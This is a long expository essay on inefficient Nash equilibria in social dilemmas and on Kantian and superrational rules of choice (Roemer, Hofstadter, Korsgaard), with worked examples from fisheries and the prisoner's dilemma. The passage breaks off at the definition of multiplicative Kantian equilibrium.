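# Inefficient Nash equilibria in social dilemmas, and moral rules of choice that aim at efficient outcomes

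## Why rational choices can leave every player worse off

In a social dilemma, each person does what is best for themselves given what the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than in some other outcome they could have reached. Overfishing is the usual example. Each crew earns more by taking a bigger catch, but the stock shrinks, and every crew ends up with less than if all had held back. Carbon emissions and tax evasion have a similar structure.

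Economists study these situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The usual remedies, such as laws, taxes and threats of retaliation, come from outside the game. But philosophers and economists have also asked whether a moral rule of choice could solve the same problems without enforcement. People appeal to such a rule when they ask "what if everyone did that?" The economist John Roemer has developed this idea into a formal theory called Kantian optimisation, in which each person asks which common change in everyone's behaviour they would like best. Whether such a rule can succeed depends on what goes wrong without it.

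### The prisoner's dilemma

A game has players, a set of actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that records how much the player likes the outcome, for whatever reason, so a generous person's payoff can rise when someone else eats. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, with no means of binding themselves, between cooperating and defecting. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately; to defect is to inform on the other. With the customary payoffs the game looks like this, the row player's payoff standing first in each cell:

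| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that does best for a player whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so defecting is also dominant for the column player.

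A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one of the four cells that qualifies. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by switching to defection. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains 1 by switching. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium even if the players can randomise. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria*, which analyses the game with these same payoffs, shows that it is also the only correlated equilibrium, a scheme in which a trusted go-between privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. A player would always gain by disobeying a recommendation to cooperate, because defecting gives a higher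 payoff whatever the other player does.

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off, and an outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is available. Mutual defection is inefficient because moving to mutual cooperation raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. The other three cells are efficient, including the lopsided ones, since any move away from (5, 0) hurts the player who has 5. Efficiency is a modest standard that does not take fairness into account. Two rational players therefore reach the only cell that both would agree to leave. Neither has made a mistake, because each would still defect after learning the other's choice in advance.

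The inefficiency comes from an externality, an effect of one player's choice on another player's payoff. A player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 or 2 and reduces the other's payoff by 3 or 4, but that loss doesn't affect the player's own payoff. When both switch, each loses more from the other's switch than they gain from their own. Computer scientists measure this inefficiency with the price of anarchy, the best total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, which here is 6 divided by 2, or 3. The measure dates from around 2000, but *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (Quattropani and Scarsini, 2020) traces the observation that selfish behaviour produces inefficiency back at least to the economist A. C. Pigou in 1920.

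### A small step together

Most real dilemmas involve amounts, such as tonnes of fish or hours of work, and a more general argument applies to these. Suppose two neighbours share a garden and each decides how many hours to work in it. If they work x₁ and x₂ hours, neighbour i's payoff is x₁ + x₂ − xᵢ²/2. Both benefit from every hour either of them works, but each extra hour is more tiring than the last for the one who works it.

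Neighbour 1 takes x₂ as given and maximises their own payoff by working one hour, where the derivative 1 − x₁ is zero. Neighbour 2 does the same, so each has a payoff of 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 at the equilibrium. If both worked 1.1 hours instead, both would be better off, with a payoff of 2.2 − 0.605 = 1.595 each.

If only one neighbour works the extra tenth of an hour, that neighbour loses just 0.005 and the other gains 0.1. The loss is small because the neighbour's hours already maximised their own payoff, and a small change near a maximum has little effect. The gain is larger because neither neighbour considered the other's payoff when choosing hours. Both therefore end up better off if each works the extra time.

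The same reasoning works for any number of players in a monotone game, one in which more of the others' action always helps each player, or always harms each player. Suppose that payoffs are smooth and that the equilibrium is interior, meaning that every player could have done a little more or a little less. Then each player's own derivative, ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ, must be zero there, or the player would move. Let everyone add a small amount ε. The change in player i's payoff is

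ε × (∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + the sum of ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ over all other players j) + terms of order ε².

At a Nash equilibrium where players could adjust their actions slightly up or down, the first derivative of each player's payoff with respect to their own action is zero. If every player changes their action by a small amount ε, the first-order change in each player's payoff therefore comes only from the others' changes. If the others' actions help, a small enough increase makes every player better off, because the first-order gain outweighs the higher-order terms. If the others' actions harm, as in fishing, everyone gains by cutting back a little.

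The argument shows that a first step exists, but not how far to go or how to keep the players there. If both neighbours in the garden work the same number of hours, two hours each is best and gives each a payoff of 2. But if one then cuts back to one hour, that neighbour gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the other gets 1.

### Dubey's theorem and its exception

In a monotone game, all the effects on others point in the same direction. Dubey (1983; journal version 1986) proved in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* that equilibria are typically inefficient even without that assumption. Suppose two players each choose a single number, x₁ and x₂. At an interior equilibrium, let b be the rate at which a small increase by player 2 changes player 1's payoff, and c the rate at which a small increase by player 1 changes player 2's. If neither rate is zero, each player can shift slightly in the direction that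 benefits the other while losing almost nothing, and both gain. Efficiency therefore requires b = 0 or c = 0. But the equilibrium conditions, one equation per player, already determine x₁ and x₂, so a third equation will hold at that point only by coincidence. The condition for efficiency is more complicated with more players, but Dubey's proof still relies on having one more equation than unknowns.

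The theorem concerns games with two or more players whose payoffs are twice continuously differentiable and whose strategy sets are simplices, which is to say line segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives. (Dubey notes that it extends to far more general shapes.) It covers an "open dense" set of such games: arbitrarily close to any game lies one in the set, and a game in the set stays there under any small enough change in payoffs. For every game in this set,

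- the number of Nash equilibria is finite;
- if a Nash equilibrium is efficient, at least one player is at a vertex, that is, a corner or end point, of their strategy set;
- if a Nash equilibrium is strong, meaning that no group of players can change its actions together so that some member gains and none loses, at most one player is off a vertex.

In Dubey's example, two players jointly pick a point in a square. Player 1 sets the horizontal coordinate, player 2 sets the vertical one, and each loses the squared distance between the chosen point and their own favourite point. If player 1's favourite is (0.2, 0.8) and player 2's is (0.8, 0.2), each sets their coordinate to 0.2, and each loses 0.36. At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), each would lose only 0.18. An equilibrium inside the square can be efficient, but only if the players agree about one of the coordinates, and almost any small change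 in their favourite points would end that agreement.

If both favourite points move off the left edge of the square, to (−0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0.2), player 1 goes as far left as the square allows and player 2 chooses 0.2. The result, (0, 0.2), is player 2's best point in the square, so no change can help player 1 without hurting player 2. This equilibrium is efficient, and it remains so if the favourite points shift a little, because player 1 is already at the end of the strategy set.

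In a finite game, each player picks from a list of actions or randomises among them, and a vertex is a pure strategy, meaning one without randomising. By Dubey's result, in almost every finite game, at least one player does not randomise in an efficient equilibrium, and no player randomises in a strong equilibrium.

The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma falls under the exception. Let the row player cooperate with probability p and the column player with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is 1 + 4q − p − pq. Its slope in p is −1 − q, which is always negative, so the row player chooses p = 0. By symmetry, the column player chooses q = 0. The equilibrium is therefore at a vertex, where the theorem allows it to be efficient or inefficient. The argument about flat hilltops does not apply either, because a small step towards cooperation lowers a player's own payoff in proportion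 to the step. If both players raise their probability of cooperating from 0 to ε, each loses about ε through their own change and gains about 4ε through the other's.

The inefficiency comes from the order of the payoffs. If we swap the 3 and the 1 in the table, so that mutual defection gives each player 3 and mutual cooperation gives each 1, defecting is still dominant and both players still defect, but the outcome is now efficient. The original game is a dilemma because both players get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and small changes in the numbers will neither create nor remove it.

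### How common the problem is

Dubey's theorem does not settle whether pure equilibria of finite games are efficient. In 1998, J. E. Cohen studied how often they are inefficient when every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010) restates Cohen's formula for the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient.

For two players with m actions each, and payoffs scaled to lie evenly between 0 and 1, we can calculate the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient. At the equilibrium, the row player's payoff x is the best of their m payoffs in that column, and the column player's payoff y is the best of their m payoffs in that row. No other cell in the same row or column can be a Pareto improvement, because one of the players earns less there. Each of the remaining (m − 1)² cells is better for both players with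 probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The equilibrium is efficient if none of them is, which has probability [1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)]^((m − 1)²). Averaging over x and y gives 8/9 with two actions each, about 0.80 with three, and about 0.60 when the number of actions is very large.

Cohen's general result is that, for any fixed number of players, the probability that an equilibrium is efficient stays above 1/e, or about 0.37, however many actions there are. If the number of actions stays fixed and the number of players grows, the probability tends to 1. This mostly reflects how hard it is to please everyone at once, since an outcome counts as efficient if every alternative would make at least one player worse off. Quattropani and Scarsini show that equilibrium payoffs can still fall well below the best available average. In a large random game with two actions per player and no ties, every pure equilibrium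 has nearly the same average payoff, which is the expected value of the larger of two draws. For payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 0.67, while their formula for the best available average gives about 0.82. In Cohen's simulations of two-player games, equilibria also rapidly became less likely to reach the highest total payoff as the number of actions rose.

Random games are a poor model of fishing grounds, because in a random game one player's change of action helps some of the others and hurts the rest at random, whereas each extra tonne a crew catches harms every other crew. Still, self-interest alone is not enough to produce a social dilemma, since in random two-by-two games it leads to an inefficient pure equilibrium only about one time in nine.

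Some games have extensive externalities but no inefficient Nash equilibria. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra 2018) considers games in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the other players' payoffs, so that uᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, u₋ᵢ), where u₋ᵢ lists everyone else's payoffs. Examples include parents who are glad when their children are happy, whatever the reason, people who envy a neighbour's contentment, and firms in a poor country whose profits raise national income and thereby one another's sales. Because the payoffs depend on one another, they must be solved for jointly. Every combination of actions must give exactly one solution, and the feedback between payoffs must not grow without bound. Both conditions must also hold when the payoffs of some players are held fixed, and each fᵢ must be continuous in the others' payoffs. Under these conditions every Nash equilibrium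 is Pareto efficient, whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both.

The proof rests on a lemma about a player considering a change of action. The change will alter the others' payoffs, which will in turn affect the player's own. Ray and Vohra show that the change is still profitable if and only if it would be profitable with the others' payoffs held fixed.

The lemma also explains why the prisoner's dilemma lies outside the class. One can write the game in the required form, with a cooperator getting 3 when the other player's payoff is 3 and 0 when it is 5. At mutual defection nobody gains by cooperating alone, so by the lemma a cooperator would get at most 1 if the other's payoff were 1. If the other's payoff were hugely negative, the cooperator's would have to be higher than that, or the feedback between the payoffs would grow without limit. Because the cooperator's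 payoff is a continuous function of the other's, the two must be equal at some value of 1 or less. Two cooperators could both get that value, but they could also get 3 each, so mutual cooperation has two solutions and the game fails the requirement of a single one.

Ray and Vohra do not suggest that their class of games is large. Most social dilemmas involve direct effects, as when one crew's catch hurts other crews by reducing the stock of fish, however little the first crew enjoys its money.

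### Remedies

The standard remedies change the payoffs or the rules. Two players who can sign a contract may agree on a fine for defecting, and in the prisoner's dilemma any fine above 2 makes cooperation dominant. A tax or subsidy works the same way when players choose how much to contribute. If each neighbour receives 1 for every hour of work in the garden, which is what that hour is worth to the other neighbour, each will choose the efficient two hours, even if a flat levy of 2 on each of them funds the subsidy. Contracts, taxes and subsidies all need an authority that can observe what people do and collect what they owe.

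The conventional explanation of cooperation without an authority is that people meet again. Suppose that two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, and each cooperates until the other defects, after which both defect for good. Defecting brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, while cooperating brings 3 in every round. If a player values each round at δ times the one before it, cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. More generally, patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs in this way, as long as each gets more than the others could hold them down to. Game theorists call general results of this kind folk theorems because the first was widely known in the field before anyone published it. *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (2024) divides the equilibria behind these theorems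 into a pattern of play that the players follow and a punishment that never happens in equilibrium.

Repeated games have many equilibria, which weakens repetition as an explanation for cooperation. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, so repetition makes cooperation possible without making it likely. The explanation also does not apply to people who meet only once or who cannot see who defected.

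A moral remedy has to work on the players themselves. It can change what they want, as in the model of *Homo moralis*, a person who cares partly about what would happen if others acted as they do. It can change how players optimise without changing what they want, as Roemer's approach does. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) also changes how players optimise. It assumes that they expect equally rational players to arrive independently at the same strategy, and under that assumption the prisoner's dilemma ends in cooperation. A remedy can also change who does the choosing, as in team reasoning, where each person works out what the group should do and then plays their part in it.

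## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma: choosing the action you would want both players to take

A Nash optimiser takes the other player's choice as fixed, and so always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A Kantian optimiser has the same payoffs but asks which action they would most like both players to take. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so a Kantian optimiser cooperates, and two Kantian optimisers do better than two Nash optimisers. A Kantian optimiser ignores the outcomes where one player gets 5 and the other 0, because the players act differently in those.

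### Simple Kantian equilibrium

Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, defines the idea for games in which every player picks from the same range of numbers, such as hours of work or tonnes of fish. A simple Kantian equilibrium is an action x* such that, for every player i and every action x in the range,

uᵢ(x*, x*, …, x*) ≥ uᵢ(x, x, …, x).

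This rule selects the single action that each player would most like everyone to take. The result is an equilibrium only in the sense that no player wants everyone to switch to another action together. A player may still gain by switching alone, and in the prisoner's dilemma either player would.

The definition also requires the players to agree on the best common action. In a symmetric game, where everyone's payoff depends in the same way on their own action and on the others', they agree because each maximises the same function. People with different tastes or abilities usually disagree, and then no simple Kantian equilibrium exists. Roemer defines other versions of the rule for such cases.

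### Why the outcome is efficient

Roemer proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient in every strictly monotone game. In a fishery, for example, where more fishing by others always hurts, the equilibrium is the catch x* that each crew would most like all crews to take. If the crews take different catches, the crew with the smallest catch would be better off if the others cut back to its level. Everyone would then be taking the same catch, and that crew likes no common catch better than x*. It is therefore worse off than it would be with everyone at x*, so no unequal arrangement is a Pareto improvement on x*. No equal arrangement is one either, since every crew likes x* at least as much as any other common catch.

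When players benefit from others doing more, as with hours of work in a shared garden, the same argument applies to the player who does the most. In the prisoner's dilemma, that player is the lone cooperator, who gets 0 but would have gotten 3 if the other player had also cooperated.

The proof requires the game to be monotone and the players to agree on x*, but they need not have the same payoffs. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, uses the battle of the sexes to show what can happen when a game is not monotone. A woman prefers a dance and a man prefers a boxing match, but each would rather go to the other's favourite together than go anywhere alone. In one of his numerical versions, each player gets 1 if they are together at that player's favourite, 0.75 if they are together at the other's, 0.01 if each goes alone to their own favourite, and 0 if each goes alone to the other's.

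The couple disagree about the best destination, so Roemer treats "go to your own favourite" as the action they have in common and lets them randomise. The best common plan is for each to go to their own favourite about half the time, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.44, slightly more than the 0.43 they would get in the randomised Nash equilibrium. But if they went to the boxing match together, she would get 0.75 and he would get 1. The Kantian rule cannot guarantee this outcome, because it requires both to choose their own favourite with the same probability.

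### Cooperating three times out of four

Randomising also matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player cooperates with probability p, using a separate coin or die. With the standard payoffs, each expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

This expected payoff increases from p = 0 to p = 1, so each player would most like both to cooperate for certain. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 8 instead of 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, defecting is still dominant, but the expected payoff from a common p becomes 1 + 6p − 4p², which is highest at p = 3/4.

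| Probability that each cooperates | Expected payoff when the temptation is 5 | Expected payoff when the temptation is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.69 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

When the temptation payoff is 8 and the other payoffs are 3, 1 and 0, each Kantian optimiser defects a quarter of the time. Both then expect 3.25, compared with 3 if they always cooperated. They gain on average from an occasional mismatch because their payoffs add up to 8 when only one cooperates and 6 when both do. With the other payoffs unchanged, full cooperation is the best common plan as long as the temptation payoff is no more than 6, twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. Above that, the best common plan includes some defection.

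This game is also strictly monotone, because a player always gains when the other becomes more likely to cooperate, whatever the player's own probability. The efficiency proof therefore applies, and no other pair of probabilities is a Pareto improvement on 3/4 and 3/4. But the players could do better by using a coin that both can see. If one defected and the other cooperated on heads, and they switched roles on tails, each would have an expected payoff of 4. Players who randomize independently cannot produce this pattern, so the equilibrium is efficient only among the plans that the game allows. Roemer (2010) describes the rule's effect as "considerable but not unqualified cooperation" in *Kantian Equilibrium*, his first journal article on the subject.

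### Cooperation without altruism

People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma may look as if they care about each other. A player who wanted the largest total payoff, and otherwise chose in the ordinary Nash way, would cooperate in the standard game, because switching from defection to cooperation raises the total from 2 to 5 if the other player defects and from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates. More generally, Roemer says that in any symmetric game the simple Kantian equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of an altered game in which each player's payoff is the sum of everyone's.

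The match is looser than he suggests. With a temptation of 8, cooperating with probability 3/4 is an equilibrium for two players who maximise the total. If one of them does so, the expected total is 6.5 whatever the other does, so the other has no reason to change. But the altered game has two more equilibria, in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects. The total is then 8, the most the game can yield, and the cooperator gets nothing. The Kantian rule never selects these equilibria, because it has both players choose the same strategy. In other symmetric games, the match may fail altogether unless the payoffs are suitably curved.

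Even where the predictions coincide, Roemer argues that the motives differ. A Kantian optimiser compares two of the player's own payoffs, 3 and 1. In his example, two people build a house together because neither could build one alone. Each wants shelter, and may not care that the other will have it too. Roemer doubts that people who cooperate are trying to maximise total payoffs, and conjectures that experiments would not support the idea. He also argues that adding up payoffs gives the Kantian outcome only when the players are alike, and that no simple change in people's wants will produce it when they differ.

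Roemer has a similar complaint about the "warm glow", the pleasure of doing good, which the economist James Andreoni used to explain giving. A large enough glow would make cooperation the dominant strategy, but Roemer thinks this explanation mistakes an effect of cooperating for its cause. He enjoys a glow when he teaches his daughter the quadratic formula, but that isn't why he teaches her.

One could also suppose that players feel bad about defecting against a cooperator. If this feeling lowers a defector's payoff by more than 2, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, since nobody feels bad about defecting against a defector, so the players would still need some way to reach the better equilibrium. Two Kantian optimisers don't have this problem in this game, because they compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and choose the one with the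 higher payoff.

### Superrationality

The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed the same rule of choice in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, as a claim about pure reason. He was uncomfortable with the conclusion that two clever people must end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the column with a postscript.

Hofstadter argues that if reason alone determines the answer to the prisoner's dilemma, every rational player will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Neither child influences the other, and their answers match because arithmetic is the same everywhere. Rational players will therefore all cooperate or all defect. A player who sees this only has to compare those two outcomes, and everyone does better if all cooperate. Hofstadter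 calls players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

He wrote to twenty friends, offering real money from the magazine, and asked each for a single choice that would count against all nineteen others at the usual payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and nothing. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would get $95. The letter told them to get as much money for themselves as possible, and not to consult each other or plan to share the winnings.

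Fourteen players defected and made $43 each, while six cooperated and made $15 each. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist known for showing how well cooperative strategies do when the game repeats, defected without qualms. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner defected with regret. Of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports, one had flipped a coin, one didn't want to appear in an international magazine as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be cheated than cheat. Hofstadter was dismayed, and wrote that the cooperation he got was for the wrong reasons.

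Hofstadter's sample was small, only twenty of his friends, and he later wished that his letter had stressed that all the players were rational. But he had picked them partly for being clever, and hardly any of them found his argument on their own. Scott Buresh, who came close, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that he would do better to defect against such a group, and did so. Hofstadter replies that a typical person should expect others to make that last calculation too.

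### My choice does not cause yours

The obvious objection is that one player's choice does not affect the other's. Hofstadter knew that his argument could sound like voodoo. Istrate (2020) notes in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* that later critics have used much the same language about Kantian choice, with Frank speaking of "voodoo causation" and Elster of "magical thinking".

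Hofstadter answers that his argument does not involve causes. He imagines the other players' replies already lying in sealed envelopes on the table. A pupil who writes 49 for 507 divided by 13, and then corrects it to 39, comes to expect different answers in the other pupils' envelopes, but does not think those answers have just changed. Similarly, a player persuaded by an argument for cooperating should expect that other rational players have found it persuasive too.

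This answer shows that Hofstadter is not relying on magic, but it does not settle which comparison a player should make. Defenders of defection can agree that rational players will choose alike but think that both will defect, because defecting earns each player one or two dollars more whatever the envelopes contain. They judge an action by its effects, whereas Hofstadter judges it by what would be true if it were the rational one. A closely related dispute in philosophy is between causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by their effects, and evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action indicates about things it does not affect.

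Even someone who accepts evidence of this kind needs a lot of it to justify cooperating. Suppose a player thinks that the other will make the same choice with probability r, whether that is to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then earns 3r on average and defecting earns r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better only if r is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random had about a 56 percent chance of having made the same choice. If that is a fair guide to how often clever people choose alike, a player who reasons from likeness should defect. This argument for cooperating is far stronger for near copies, such as two computers running the same program, than for two people who happen to be intelligent.

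Superrational players can also choose at random. In the standard dilemma, Hofstadter calculated that if both players cooperate with probability p, each expects a payoff of 1 + 3p − p². This is highest at p = 1, so randomizing doesn't help. Randomizing is essential in his Platonia dilemma, in which a rich eccentric offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends in their name, provided that exactly one does. The best common plan is for each person to send their name with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 percent chance that somebody wins, or nearly 2 percent for each player.

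A player who loses the die roll may as well send the name anyway, since otherwise they are certain to get nothing. Hofstadter replies that people who would do this never really decided to follow the die. That may be a fair account of what it means to decide, but it does not give the losers a reason to stick to their decision.

### Trust removes the fear but not the temptation

Roemer does not rely on players reasoning alike. He thinks people ask the Kantian question when they are in a situation of solidarity, meaning that they are objectively in the same boat, not that they have warm feelings for one another. A symmetric game represents this situation mathematically. A person who takes the action they would like everyone to take must also be able to trust others to do the same. Such trust comes from past experience or cultural conventions. Roemer therefore concedes that in a truly one-shot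 game, with no history behind it, the rational solution is the Nash equilibrium.

This is a large concession, since the rule looked most impressive in the one-shot dilemma. Trust also does not seem to be enough by itself. If I am confident that you will cooperate, I no longer risk ending up with nothing, but I am still tempted to defect, because I would get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

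Another puzzle Hofstadter described shows the difference. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Someone who trusts the others not to push has no reason to push, because $1,000 is better than $100. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, who invented the puzzle, said he would push anyway, even if the others were logicians.

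Wolf may have been right, because refraining is worth less than $100 on average if each of the other nineteen pushes with a probability of more than about 11 percent. Hofstadter describes how a slight doubt can grow, since anyone who notices their own hesitation has reason to suspect the others of hesitating too. Players who trust each other to refrain have no reason to push. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, as Hofstadter observes, players are tempted to defect because they hope the other player will do something different, and trusting the other player only strengthens that hope.

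So something has to stop a trusting player from taking the 5. In his 2015 paper, Roemer said that playing the strategy one would like everyone to play was motivated entirely by self-interest and was "not irrational". It is hard to see how that can be right for a player who could take the 5. By 2018 he said that many people cooperate because they think it is right, not because they fear punishment. He mentions recycling, which many people do although it is a nuisance and often nobody is watching. On this view, morality is a way of optimising and does not add anything to what people want.

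Roemer's critics noticed the shift. In 2020 the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics* published a symposium on his book *How We Cooperate*, to which the philosopher Peter Vallentyne contributed *Roemer on the Rationality of Cooperation*. Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, admits that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimisation is a rational approach, in some situations, or a moral one.

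The moral reading seems to me much stronger. A selfish player who trusts the other will get more by defecting, so the rule does not help selfish players get more. It describes someone who refuses to treat their own choice as a special case. This person need not believe that their choice influences anyone, so the charge of magical thinking does not apply to them. They may still need to trust the others, if only because few people think morality requires them to let themselves be exploited.

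### Is the rule Kant's?

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is to act only on a maxim that you could will to be a universal law. A maxim is roughly a personal policy that joins an action to a purpose, such as "to get money, I will make a promise that I don't intend to keep". In the symposium, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees objected that Roemer's theory prescribes an action, whereas Kant's imperative concerns the maxim on which one acts. Roemer replied that he presumed they were correct.

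*Kantian Free Riding* (Wieland, 2024) applies the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's version of Kant's test to a social dilemma. A thousand fishers agree to clean up a polluted lake. One of them reasons that if enough others help, the lake will be clean anyway, and if too few do, helping is a waste of time, so it is better to stay at home. The test is whether the means would still work if everyone with the same purpose adopted them. If all the fishers stayed at home, the fish would die, and the fisher cares about the fish more than about a day off. The plan works only if others do not follow it, so the fisher is making an exception of themselves.

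Roemer's rule also rules out staying at home, but for a different reason. A Kantian optimiser compares the outcomes of all the possible common actions and picks the one they like best. Korsgaard's test rejects a maxim if universal adoption would defeat the maxim's purpose, without ranking anything. The recommendations of Roemer's rule also depend on the payoffs. When the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rises to 8, the rule has both players defect a quarter of the time, whereas Korsgaard's test does not produce such probabilities.

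The two share a weakness, which is that they can reject harmless behaviour. Suppose I decide to play tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty then. If everyone did the same, the courts would be full, so my maxim fails the test even though there is nothing wrong with it. The philosopher Allen Wood concludes that the test cannot distinguish free riding from harmless coordination without an independent moral principle. Wieland thinks it can. The tennis player cares what other people prefer and would be willing to arrange things differently if they also wanted Sunday mornings, whereas the fisher who stays at home does so whether or not the others would like to stay at home too. Wieland proposes that this indifference to other people's preferences is what makes free riding wrong.

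Roemer's rule allows tennis but can lead to an inefficient outcome. Suppose two players each want to practise alone on a single court that is free on Saturday and Sunday. Each gets 1 if they choose different days and 0 if they choose the same day. Their best common plan is for each to toss a coin, which gives each 1/2 on average, whereas choosing different days would give each 1. Wieland's idea of adapting to what others prefer would help only if the players could find out those preferences, which they can't do in a one-shot game without communication.

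### Finding the equilibrium

If the players do not randomise, a simple Kantian equilibrium of a symmetric game is easy to find. One compares the payoff each action would give every player if everyone took it, and chooses the action with the highest. Istrate shows that finding such an equilibrium becomes hard when players may randomise, even in two-player games.

His proof uses networks. Let the actions be the points of a network, and let both players get 1 if they pick two linked points and 0 otherwise, including when they pick the same point. Suppose the network contains k points that are all linked to one another. If both players choose among these points with equal probability, they fail only when they pick the same one, so they get 1 − 1/k on average. A theorem that Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 implies that when k is the size of the largest such group, the players can do no better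 than this by both using some other set of probabilities. Anyone who could work out the best common payoff would therefore also know the size of the largest fully linked group, and finding that size is a well-known NP-hard problem. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

The difficulty does not arise in symmetric coordination games, where players get something only if their actions match and everyone gets the same amount. Randomising can only cause mismatches in these games, so the best single action is also the best plan.

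A different problem arises when two actions are equally good for everyone to take. In one of Istrate's games, both players get 5 if both choose C and also if both choose E, but if one chooses C and the other E they get 1 and 2. Both actions are simple Kantian equilibria, so a player who wants to do what everyone should do cannot tell which to choose. With three players and two equally good actions, choosing at random can reduce the expected payoff to a quarter of what they would get by all choosing the same one. Such ties are a particular problem for Hofstadter, whose argument starts from the assumption that only one answer is rational.

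In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) turn the rule into a learning algorithm for software agents that do not know the payoffs in advance. It adapts Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward each action will eventually bring. A Kant-Q agent estimates only the reward from all agents taking the same action, and updates its estimates only when it receives a signal that they have just done so. The researchers prove that in symmetric games, including ones whose circumstances change during play, all the agents' estimates converge to the same values, and that the actions with the highest values form a simple Kantian equilibrium.

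In their experiments, the agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary Q-learners defected, and up to 200 of them kept a simulated fishery going with equal catches. Because so many agents would almost never choose the same action by chance, they used a shared random signal when trying out new actions. The algorithm looks only for equilibria without randomising, so with a temptation of 8 it would reach a payoff of 3 and miss the 3.25 available through randomising. It is also vulnerable to defectors, because an agent that learns only from rounds in which everyone chose the same action learns nothing from rounds in which another agent exploits it.

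## A fishing lake and a hunting party: cooperation between people who differ

People who share a lake usually differ in their boats, their skill and how much they like early mornings. Suppose two fishers put in E₁ and E₂ units of effort, for a total of E, and each unit catches 12 − E fish. Fisher 1 then catches E₁(12 − E) fish and fisher 2 catches E₂(12 − E). Effort also tires them. Fisher 1 finds E₁ units as bad as losing E₁²/2 fish, and fisher 2 finds E₂ units as bad as losing E₂² fish, so the same effort is twice as hard on fisher 2.

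If both put in the same effort e, fisher 1's payoff is 12e − 2.5e², which is highest at e = 2.4, and fisher 2's is 12e − 3e², which is highest at e = 2. They disagree about the best common effort, so the game has no simple Kantian equilibrium. Compromising on 2.2 units each would be wasteful, because the last unit would be a burden equal to about 2.2 fish for fisher 1 and 4.4 for fisher 2. They could catch as much with less total burden if fisher 1 did more of the work.

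The two fishers could disagree like this even if they had the same tastes. Roemer measures effort in efficiency units, so an hour of a skilled fisher's time counts for more than an hour of a beginner's. If two people feel the same about fish and hours of work, the more skilled one will still find a unit of effort less tiring, because it takes less time. In this example, the only difference may be that fisher 1 gets about 1.4 times as much done in an hour.

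### Changing everyone's effort by the same percentage

Roemer gets around the disagreement by having people compare common changes instead of common actions. A fisher who thinks of fishing 5 percent longer asks whether she would like everyone to fish 5 percent longer. She does not consider how her extra fishing would affect the others, only how theirs would affect her if they did the same. A multiplicative Kantian equilibrium is a set of efforts that no player would like to see multiplied by a common factor:

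uᵢ(E₁, …, Eₙ) ≥ uᵢ(rE₁, …, rEₙ) for every player i and every r ≥ 0.

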